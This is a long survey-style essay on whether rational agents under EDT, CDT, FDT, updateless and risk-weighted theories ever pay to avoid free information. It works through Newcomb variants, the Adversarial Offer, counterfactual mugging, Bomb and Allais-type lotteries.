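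Principled ratificationism has problems in other cases. In Andy Egan's psychopath button case, pressing a button kills all psychopaths. The agent would like that and is fairly sure that it isn't a psychopath, but thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable, so the theory rules out both, though refraining seems clearly better. The proof about looking also assumes that the acts available after looking are not themselves evidence about the states. This is true of the coin bet but false of many of the problems on which CDT and its rivals disagree.

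### Nielsen's theorem

A more recent theorem, from Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024), seems to contradict Maher's. It covers theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging the utilities of the possible worlds, weighted by the agent's credences under that supposition. These theories differ in how they define supposing. EDT conditionalizes on the act. Some versions of CDT use imaging, which moves the credence in each possible world to the worlds that might have been actual if the agent had performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, for example, imaging on two-boxing moves the credence in "one-boxes, and box B is full" to "two-boxes, and box B is full", and leaves the total credence that box B is full unchanged.

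Nielsen proved that a theory of this type never gives free information a negative value, in any decision problem and for any finite partition of possible answers, if and only if it uses imaging and the agent learns by conditionalizing. Under imaging, the share of a world's credence that moves to another world doesn't depend on how much credence the first world had, so imaging an average of credences gives the average of their images. The agent's present credences are an average of the credences it might have after learning, so the second line of Good's proof holds. That line failed under EDT when the agent could look inside box B.

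Nielsen's theorem is consistent with the fact that, under CDT, Maher's agent should not look, because the theorem's inequality does not include the act of looking. It compares choosing on present credences with choosing after conditionalizing on e, and weighs each e by the agent's present credence in it. The theorem therefore covers cases where getting the answer gives the agent no evidence beyond the answer itself.

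In the coin bet, suppose the witness gives her report before the agent has decided whether to ask for it. The agent's credence in heads moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and it bets only if she said "heads". By Nielsen's inequality the report can't have a negative value, and here it is worth $1.40. If the agent has to ask, it learns both what she said and that it asked, which together are worth −$2. So Nielsen is right that CDT values knowledge, even though, as Maher says, it may advise against seeking it.

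Defenders of CDT can use this to respond to the criterion. The agent would be glad to overhear the witness's report, and wants only to avoid betting on the basis of having asked for it. Still, asking is free, the coin is already in place, and the bet is the same whether or not the agent asks. CDT therefore recommends paying to avoid some information that is free by the definition used here.

### The Adversarial Offer

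In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a simpler way for a follower of CDT to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both know this.

Whichever box he buys has only a 0.25 probability of containing $3, so his expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. Under CDT, the buyer must use the credences he had before choosing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and buying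 that box seems to have an expected return of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it, and as soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it was a bad purchase.

The scheme needs very little accuracy, which weakens the obvious defence that nobody could predict a buyer this well. If the seller were right 60% of the time, she could put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect a profit of at least $0.125, and the seller would expect to gain $0.10. People are at least somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020, and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

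A buyer who could secretly toss a coin to choose a box would do better, since he would find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, so whether he tosses one depends on how he breaks ties. The seller can also punish randomising, for example by emptying both boxes if she sees him reach for a coin. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help. Without a coin, none of the three options is ratifiable, since a buyer who knows he will take one box would rather have the other, and one who knows he will buy nothing expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one.

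Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box and can expect to lose $0.25 whichever he picks. CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20, a certain loss that he could have avoided by keeping his money on both days.

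The fault seems to lie in Tuesday's choice, because a buyer who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. On Monday, a follower of CDT treats his future purchase as evidence about what is in the boxes, just as he would treat someone else's purchase. He stops treating it as evidence on Tuesday, when the purchase is the act he is choosing.

In Maher's case only the later self uses the evidence that looking provides, whereas with the boxes only the earlier self uses the evidence that buying provides. Maher's agent can at least point to having listened in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction has already been made by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes.

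*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online essay by Abram Demski, uses a similar gap to build a sure loss without the Monday decision. The agent makes a side bet in the same act as its main choice and can make another immediately afterwards. Suppose the buyer pays for a box and, in the same act, pays 45 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the box is full. He values the ticket at 50 cents or more when he buys it, but a moment later he values it at 25 cents and sells it back for 30. A buyer who foresaw this would refuse the ticket. Oesterheld and Conitzer face the same difficulty with an offer to undo the purchase, which is why they put their extra decision first.

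### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that CDT evaluates the boxes by the buyer's credences before deliberation. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. As the buyer inclines towards one box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, so he can't rationally settle on it and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than a follower of EDT, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

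If she can foresee it, Schwarz says, the problem has no stable solution. He doesn't find it appealing to say that buying a box is then the right choice, and thinks buying nothing is intuitively better. He could also accept that there is no rational advice to give. In that case, paying the $0.20 is a sensible precaution for someone who expects to buy a box "stupidly", and the mistake is the buyer's rather than a fault in CDT.

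This is a fair defence of Schwarz's own theory, but it gives up the simple rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack. It is also incomplete, since a theory on which every option is unstable needs a further reason for preferring to buy nothing. The defence would not help in the coin bet, because refusing to listen is stable there, and an undecided agent who keeps updating on its own inclinations only becomes surer that it should refuse.

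Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other repairs. On Tuesday, a buyer could follow the plan that CDT would have picked on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but he would still buy a box if there had been no Monday decision. Or he could hold a range of credences about each box and judge the box by the worst of them. He then buys nothing and still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### A fact or an option

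Yudkowsky has cited the Adversarial Offer as something that followers of CDT would pay not to be told about. In the published version, though, on Monday the buyer already knows the price, the rule for filling the boxes and the seller's accuracy. He pays $0.20 to remove an option, not to avoid learning anything. That is strange, but it violates a different principle, that an extra option should never make an agent worse off.

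Hearing about an offer provides both information and an option, because someone who never hears that the boxes are for sale can't buy one. Such news therefore doesn't qualify as free information. A buyer who refuses to listen to the seller may only be avoiding the option to buy.

To separate learning about the scheme from having the option to buy, suppose the boxes are on sale whether or not the buyer hears anything. There is a one in four chance that the seller has used her scheme, which is to fill the boxes according to which one she predicts he would buy if he knew about the scheme. Otherwise, both boxes are empty. Before he chooses, a friend offers to tell him truthfully whether she has used it.

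If he doesn't ask, he buys nothing. Even if he were certain that the scheme would fill both boxes, a box would be worth only 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to him. If he asks, then three times in four he hears that the boxes are empty and buys nothing. One time in four he hears that she has used the scheme and, following CDT, he buys a box at an expected loss of $0.25. The friend's answer is therefore worth 0.25 × −$0.25, or about −6 cents. He has the same three options whether or not he asks, and the act of asking neither affects what is in the boxes nor provides evidence about it.

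So Yudkowsky's point holds in a modified case, where the buyer does pay to avoid a fact. A follower of EDT or FDT would buy nothing whatever the friend said, and would value the answer at zero. So would a follower of CDT who could bind himself to buy nothing. Schwarz could say again that the buyer is guarding against his own mistake, like Khan's prisoner, who expected the worm to corrupt his reasoning. But on the orthodox version of CDT, the buyer would rather not know because he expects to follow the theory correctly.

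## Theories that choose a policy in advance

An agent that could bind its later self would not pay to keep box B closed if it followed EDT, or to avoid the witness if it followed CDT. Some theories make such binding unnecessary. Agents that follow them work out which policy looks best from an earlier standpoint, then carry it out whatever they have learned since.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the plainest version. He considers strategies that assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's credences and utilities at the time and the acts open to it. The value of a strategy S is

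C(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over every way w that the world might be, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it acts as S prescribes. Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. The theory has an evidential and a causal version, depending on the kind of supposition. The agent needs no willpower and need never have made a plan. New information can still change what the agent does, because a strategy can assign different acts to different credences, but it can't change which strategy is best.

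Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed online in 2009, works in much the same way. In a comment on Soto's online essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky writes that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted.

FDT reaches a similar result in a different way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent has beliefs P, a map G of what depends on what, and an observation x. It ranks each act by the expected utility if its decision procedure, given P, G and x, were to output that act. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, whereas a CDT agent conditionalizes on x before comparing its options. When an FDT agent sees a full box, it chooses its response to full boxes and still gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty.

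### Why an informed policy is never worse

Suppose an agent can learn the answer to some question before it acts, and ranks policies from a standpoint before it learns anything.

1. Let a be the best act for an agent who doesn't learn the answer.
2. An agent who does learn it can adopt the policy "do a, whatever the answer is". If nobody reacts to the agent's being informed, this policy is worth exactly as much as doing a in ignorance.
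3. That policy is one of those open to the informed agent, so its best policy is worth at least as much.

Good's theorem needs much more than the argument about policies does. His proof assumes that the agent's credences average out over the possible answers, and that the agent conditionalizes and then maximises expected utility. The argument about policies needs none of these premises, and the agent doesn't even have to rank policies by expected utility. But the agent must carry out its policy even when another act has come to look better.

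Dropping those premises makes a difference in the coin bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails. In the version where a machine picks a positive integer, an agent who conditionalizes becomes certain of heads whatever number it sees, so it should pay up to $2 not to look. Judged before looking, betting whatever the number is would be a bad policy, and the agent could instead choose to bet only if the number is 10 or lower. Such a number comes up with probability 1023/1024 after heads and 0 after tails, so this policy is worth 0.5 × 1023/1024 × $6, or just under $3. In the unmarked clock case, where the glance was worth −$5, the agent loses nothing by glancing if it can stick to declining the bet.

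The condition about reactions is essential. Suppose a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put the coin heads up for agents she expected to refuse the witness's report, and tails up for all others. Under FDT, refusing and then betting is worth 0.9 × $6 − 0.1 × $10 = $4.40, while listening is worth nothing, so an agent should pay up to $4.40 to avoid hearing the witness.

### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares prove their claim

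Yudkowsky and Soares state in three places that followers of FDT don't put a negative value on information, but they never prove it. The only reason they give, in parentheses, is that this is a side effect of always acting as one would have precommitted to act. That is close to the argument above but omits the condition about reactions. Yudkowsky supplies that condition in his comment on Soto's essay, where he makes an exception for cases in which a "perverse" agent punishes people for having learned something.

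Under the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, an agent chooses its response to each observation separately. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once. The difference between the two versions affects the value of information, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they can tell, it matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

Suppose a perfect predictor pays $100 to an agent who would say "yes" however a coin landed, $10 to one who would say "no" however it landed, and nothing to anyone whose answer would depend on the coin. An agent who can't see the coin says "yes" and gets $100. An agent who sees heads is choosing only its response to heads. If it is more than 10/11 confident that it would say "no" to tails, "no" is the better response to heads as well. The same reasoning applies to tails, so its confidence is justified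 and it gets $10. Seeing the coin is therefore worth −$90 to this agent. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) could avoid this loss if G, its map of what depends on what, linked the two responses, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to draw such maps is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Only the version of FDT that chooses a whole policy is sure to avoid the loss.

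### The visible box

EDT recommends taking both boxes when the contents of box B are visible, so an agent who follows it should pay not to look. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and fills box B if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that box B is full.

| Policy | If the predictor is right (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
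| Leave the $1,000 if box B is full, take it if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always take the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 if box B is full, leave it if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

An agent who can't see into box B does best to take only that box, for an expected $990,000. Looking is therefore worth $10, compared with −$979,000 under EDT. The gain comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor is wrong and the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000.

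Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result by evaluating one response at a time. If q is the agent's credence that it would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, then leaving the $1,000 behind when the other box is full is worth $990,000 + $10q. Taking it is worth $10,010 + $990q, after correcting a misprint in their total. An agent who sees a full box and considers taking both supposes that its procedure responds to full boxes by taking both. In that case the predictor would very probably have left the box empty, so the agent does not imagine walking away with $1,001,000.

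The coin bet with a $1 bonus, where looking was worth −$5.77 under EDT, works the same way. Suppose the predictor places the coin heads up if she expects that the agent, on seeing heads, would bet without claiming the bonus. An agent who would do that, and would decline the bet on seeing tails, can expect 0.99 × $6 = $5.94. Betting without looking is worth $5.84, so looking is worth 10 cents.

### Counterfactual mugging

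An agent that conditionalizes before it chooses can pay to avoid information, even if it treats other people's predictions as depending on its own decision. In the standard example, counterfactual mugging, someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

Suppose the agent must state at noon whether it will pay if the coin landed tails, and the predictor, who is always right, makes her prediction that afternoon. At eleven that morning, a friend offers to tell the agent how the coin landed.

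If the agent turns the friend down, agreeing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend agreeing. If an agent following EDT or CDT listens and hears "tails", it conditionalizes and becomes certain that it won't receive the $10,000. Paying then looks like a loss of $100, so it refuses. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent gets nothing on heads either. Being told is therefore worth −$4,950, and under both theories the agent should pay any amount less than $4,950 to keep the friend quiet.

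The same goes for an agent that reasons about the outputs of its decision procedure but conditionalizes on "tails" first. It one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but here it refuses to hand over the $100, because the prediction affects only money that it is now certain it won't get. FDT differs from CDT both in what the agent supposes and in how it uses observations, and the second difference removes the agent's reason to pay to avoid the friend's answer. An agent that chose its policy before eleven would hand over the $100 on hearing "tails". Its policy is worth $4,950 whether or not the friend speaks, so the friend's answer has zero value.

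### The price of passing the test

An agent in this problem cannot have all of the following features:

- It agrees to pay if it doesn't know how the coin landed.
- It would give up nothing to avoid being told.
- It never hands over $100 when it knows it will get nothing in return.

An agent who lacked the first feature would turn down a bet worth $4,950. So a theory that meets the criterion here must recommend paying $100 for nothing. Similarly, in the visible box case, a theory that recommends one-boxing when box B is closed and never gives looking a negative value must recommend leaving the visible $1,000 behind, since only policies that do so are worth at least $990,000. CDT avoids that consequence by recommending two-boxing whether box B is closed or visible, but it can't avoid the consequence in the mugging in a similar way.

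The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this drawback is too serious. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, an online reply to his critique, quotes his objection at length. He holds that an agent who is certain what each option would bring should choose the best one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs $100. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she predicted "right", so the bomb is there. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction. Under FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box and burn to death.

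Taking the left-hand box is hard to fault as a policy. It saves $100 almost every time, and is worth its tiny risk unless the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent reading the note, and is equally accurate for agents who don't read it. An agent who follows EDT takes the left-hand box for free if it doesn't read the note, but pays $100 for the right-hand one if it does. The note is therefore worth about −$100 to it. An agent who follows FDT expects to lose nothing by reading the note, but only because it would ignore the warning.

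*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that agents with this policy almost never meet the bomb. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. The comparison is weak because the passengers didn't know the plane would crash, whereas the agent chooses after reading the note. It shows that the policy was reasonable, which MacAskill need not deny, but not that the agent should still follow it.

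Another commenter replies that the scene may never take place outside the predictor's simulation, and that the agent's choice helps determine whether it does. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, responds to a similar suggestion about blackmail that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. An agent who seriously thought it might be in the simulation would have an ordinary reason to take the left-hand box, because that would keep the bomb out of it. But it would be uncertain of its payoffs, so MacAskill's principle wouldn't apply.

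Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case with the same structure in which many people have the opposite intuition. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. The driver can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent who would pay on arrival can expect to lose $10,990, and one who wouldn't can expect to lose $990,000. Many people think the agent should pay even once it is safe, although it gains nothing by paying then. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gratitude may influence this judgement, and conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That also weakens the intuition that it is absurd to leave behind money one can see.

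### Other objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz calls FDT's advice about blackmail "insane". In the example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and knows that the problem will never recur. Under FDT, the victim should refuse if blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer demands $1,000. Under FDT, the agent should refuse as long as the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a thousand, even after the agent has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

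He also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among agents facing the same full box, the one who follows CDT leaves with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT do better only if we also count their better chance of finding a full box. Schwarz prefers to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By his measure, it can be right to pay not to look in one problem and to take both visible boxes in the next, and a theory that recommends both has no further fault. His measure therefore weakens both the criterion and the case for FDT.

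In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable existence to none. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have one. A commenter objects that if the father's and son's choices were perfectly correlated, the story would need an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replies that he meant the correlation to be imperfect, and that he sees no meaningful sense in which followers of FDT then do better. The example isn't a problem for the causal version of cohesive decision theory, because the son's strategy doesn't affect what his father did.

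Schwarz points out that the suppositions FDT relies on are mathematical falsehoods, from which anything follows, and that nobody has a good model of how to assign probabilities under them. He also asks whether, when we suppose a different output for one problem, we may hold fixed the outputs for other problems. This matters for the policy argument because an informed decision and an uninformed one count as different problems in FDT. The argument's second step assumes that doing a after any answer is worth the same as doing a in ignorance, and nobody can check this assumption until FDT has a settled account of these suppositions.

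MacAskill raises related doubts about when a prediction depends on the agent's procedure. If the predictor goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, FDT recommends two-boxing. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts this. The agent would then take both boxes whether or not it looked, so looking would have zero value. MacAskill adds that if we gradually turn a crude physical cause into a predictor, FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point. The reply is that FDT's advice turns on whether the process depends on the agent's procedure, however much or little it resembles an agent. This leaves open where dependence begins.

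He also describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on what the sign means in the foreign country. The defence is that both contain the same calculation, however people read the display. This answers the objection about calculators, but it is harder to apply to a predictor who works from a rough impression of someone's character.

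### Commitment as an excuse

A defender of EDT or CDT can say that paying to avoid information is just a misfortune of agents who can't bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way about other cases in 2004. Meacham states their view as the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. By this principle, the payment in Optional Newcomb wouldn't count against a theory that recommends it.

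Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem from one in which it can't. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a result that no theory could avoid unless the agent could bind itself. But cohesive decision theory avoids such results without binding, so the weaker principle doesn't excuse the theories that produce them.

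Meacham's answer is only as plausible as cohesive decision theory. Critics ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its present ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising present expected utility, the question assumes the standard theory. It is also unclear which credences count as initial. The first ones an agent ever had seem arbitrary, so he prefers those it ought to have with no evidence.

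*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* interprets the wider dispute as one about commitment. MacAskill similarly says that CDT and EDT assess acts directly, while FDT is about which decision procedure is best to have. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* agrees that lifetime utility is the aim. If the theories do address different questions, the criterion gives FDT less of an advantage, because followers of EDT and CDT would also choose in advance to have a procedure that never made them pay to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat the criterion as secondary, saying they would plausibly endorse "self-blinding" if it were important for getting more utility.

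### Ignoring a fact instead of avoiding it

Soto argues that updateless agents face a trade-off. An agent that adapts its actions to what it learns can respond well to the facts, but others may exploit this. In the game of Chicken, if one driver would swerve on seeing that the other had committed to driving straight, the other has a reason to commit. An updateless agent may therefore decide in advance to drive straight whatever it sees, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

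In the visible-box problem, an agent who ignores what it sees acts much like one who pays not to look. An agent who follows EDT and pays $1 to keep box B closed expects $989,999, while one who follows FDT and looks expects $990,010. Both nearly always leave the $1,000 behind. The $11 difference is the $1 fee plus an expected $10 from using the information when the box is empty. Ignoring a fact is cheaper than avoiding it and can be more selective. It doesn't count as avoidance under the criterion, because the agent gives up nothing to stay ignorant.

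A policy chosen in advance may still be bad, because the agent's credences when choosing it may have been poor. The argument about policies guarantees only that an informed policy looks at least as good as an uninformed one by those credences. In reply to Yudkowsky, Soto says that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they hold on to early beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another. He knows of no general rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for deciding which facts its acts should depend on.

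Real avoidance returns when an agent has to think to find its policy, because thinking can reveal facts before the policy is in place. Suppose the counterfactual mugging depends on whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, and the agent initially thinks each equally likely. One commenter on Soto's essay suggests that agents should update on their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that they never have a reason to stop thinking. But if such an agent works out the digit before it answers and finds that it would have to pay, it will refuse, so it should pay up to $4,950 to put off the calculation. The commenter accepts such losses because they think these cases are probably rare. Soto is less confident, because agents that bargain may often face problems with the same structure, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes.

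## Risk avoidance and imprecise probabilities

An agent can also want to avoid the witness when nobody has predicted anything and the choice to listen isn't evidence of anything. Suppose someone tossed an ordinary coin before the agent arrived, so that EDT, CDT and FDT agree on the probability of heads. Good's theorem can still fail, because its proof assumes that the agent has an exact credence in each state and values an act at its expected utility. Some philosophers and economists think a rational agent can violate one or other of these assumptions.

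### Risk-weighted expected utility

One can work out an expected utility from the bottom up, by starting with the worst outcome and adding each improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility adjusts those probabilities. If an act has possible utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its value is

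REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, possible improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses an imaginary agent, Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p².

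Rhoda can take or decline the coin bet, which wins $6 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Without information from the witness, she values it at −$10 + 0.25 × $16 = −$6 and declines. If the witness, who is right 80% of the time, says "heads", she values the bet at −$10 + 0.64 × $16 = $0.24 and takes it. If the witness says "tails", she declines.

Before the witness speaks, Rhoda can foresee all this. Listening would mean losing $10 with probability 0.1, getting nothing with probability 0.5 and winning $6 with probability 0.4. She values that prospect at

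−$10 + r(0.9) × $10 + r(0.4) × $6 = −$10 + $8.10 + $0.96 = −$0.94

Refusing to listen is worth $0, so Rhoda should be willing to pay any amount less than 94 cents to avoid a report that was worth $1.40 to an expected utility maximiser.

A win is four times as likely as a loss at both stages, but the weight Rhoda gives each outcome depends on how it ranks among all the possible outcomes. After "heads", the win has a weight of 0.64 and the loss 0.36, which is just enough to make up for the loss being larger. Beforehand, the win is the best of a wider range of outcomes and has only a 40% chance, so its weight is 0.16, while the loss has a weight of 0.19.

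The value of the report does not rise steadily with the witness's reliability.

| How often the witness is right | Value to an expected utility maximiser | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.00 | $0 |
| 80% | $1.40 | −$0.94 |
| 90% | $2.20 | $0.24 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $1.50 |

Rhoda would ignore a witness who was right 75% of the time, so that witness can't hurt her. A witness who is right between about 79% and 88% of the time does harm her, because the report is good enough to make her bet but not good enough to make the bet attractive beforehand. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that perfect information never has a negative value for agents of this general kind if they satisfy a weak dominance axiom, as the last row of the table illustrates.

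The main motivation for the theory is a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) give a version in which the agent holds one of a hundred lottery tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
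| L2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $990.10 |
| L3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $12.10 |
| L4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $20 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, and L4 to L3 because neither is safe and L4 may pay more. No assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts makes both preferences maximise expected utility, since the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both lotteries pay the same on those tickets. Rhoda has both preferences. She also prefers not to know whether her ticket is among the first eleven when she chooses between L1 and L2. If she learned that it was, L2 would be worth about $1,653 to her and she would switch to it. Finding out would therefore give her the same payoffs as choosing L2, which she likes less than L1, so she should pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

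### Buchak's defence

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, accepts that looking for more evidence is sometimes irrational as a means to one's ends, even apart from its cost. Evidence can mislead by making it reasonable to do something that turns out worse than what one would have done without it. She argues that the chance of being helped does not always make up for this risk.

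In the coin bet, the witness misleads Rhoda if she says "heads" when the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.1 and costs Rhoda $10. The witness helps her by correctly saying "heads", which has a probability of 0.4 and gains her $6. An expected utility maximiser calculates 0.4 × $6 − 0.1 × $10 = $1.40. With Rhoda's weights, the sum is 0.16 × $6 − 0.19 × $10 = −$0.94.

This explains the refusal without assuming that Rhoda fears the truth or expects to reason badly. But it would persuade only someone who already thought that an agent may weight outcomes as she does. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak connects the point with religious and everyday faith, which she says involves ending the search for evidence and acting on the supposition that something is true. If expected utility theory is correct, this can be rational when gathering more evidence or delaying has drawbacks.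 Under a more permissive theory, faith is rational in more circumstances.

### Wakker's result

Rhoda's refusal does not depend on the details of Buchak's formula. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traces such refusals to violations of a condition called independence. Independence requires anyone who prefers A to B also to prefer "A if E happens, otherwise C" to "B if E happens, otherwise C", whatever E and C are. Wakker's argument concerns an agent who prefers A to B but prefers the second of these gambles to the first.

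1. Someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether E has happened before she chooses between the mixtures.
2. If she accepts and hears that E has happened, she will choose A, because she prefers it to B. If E hasn't happened, she will get C. Accepting therefore gives her the mixture with A.
3. If she refuses, she will choose the mixture with B, which she prefers.
4. She therefore refuses the information, and would give up something to avoid it.

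In the coin bet, E is the witness saying "heads", A is taking the bet, and B and C are both getting nothing. Rhoda prefers A to B once she has heard "heads", but she prefers getting nothing for certain to getting A if E occurs and C otherwise.

Wakker assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that her preferences are transitive, and that they satisfy a continuity condition. Given these assumptions, an agent who satisfies independence maximises expected utility. So if Wakker is right, anyone who never declines free information must be an expected utility maximiser. Ye points out a small gap in the argument. If the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures, then without a further assumption the argument shows only that she is indifferent to the information, which the criterion allows.

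Wakker considers the objection that his argument tacitly assumes dynamic consistency. That would make it nearly circular, since dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence. He replies that his argument only requires the agent to foresee what she will choose, and that she may well wish she could choose something else. He also concedes that one may suspect the argument of being circular in another way, with every apparent exception explained away by saying that the information must have changed something besides her beliefs.

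Wakker hopes that his result will count in favour of independence. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives a related argument based on L. J. Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win. By the principle, he should buy it without knowing who will win. If an agent looks before choosing, then whatever she sees, she will be at least as satisfied with her choice as with the one she would have made without looking. By the same principle, she should want to look.

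Rhoda violates this principle. She would be glad to have listened after "heads" and would not mind having listened after "tails", yet beforehand she would pay not to listen. Some will think this absurd enough to refute her theory. But someone who finds Allais's preferences reasonable can argue that refusing free information must sometimes be reasonable too. The two sides disagree about a single feature of Rhoda's preferences, which makes her cautious in the lottery and leads her to refuse the witness's offer. The criterion therefore adds something only if intuitions about the witness's offer are clearer than intuitions about the lottery.

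### Avoiding evidence for the sake of accuracy

Buchak distinguishes the practical question of whether evidence helps an agent achieve her ends from the epistemic question of whether it helps her grasp the truth. A defender of risk avoidance could say that Rhoda is practically right to refuse the witness but epistemically at fault, which would explain why her refusal seems wrong. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this explanation fails because, on Buchak's theory, avoiding evidence can be epistemically better too.

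They treat accuracy as what has value. An agent's credence x in a proposition X is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if X is true, or to 0 if X is false. A common measure is −(v − x)², where v is 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that, with measures of this kind, an agent who maximises expected accuracy should always gather relevant evidence.

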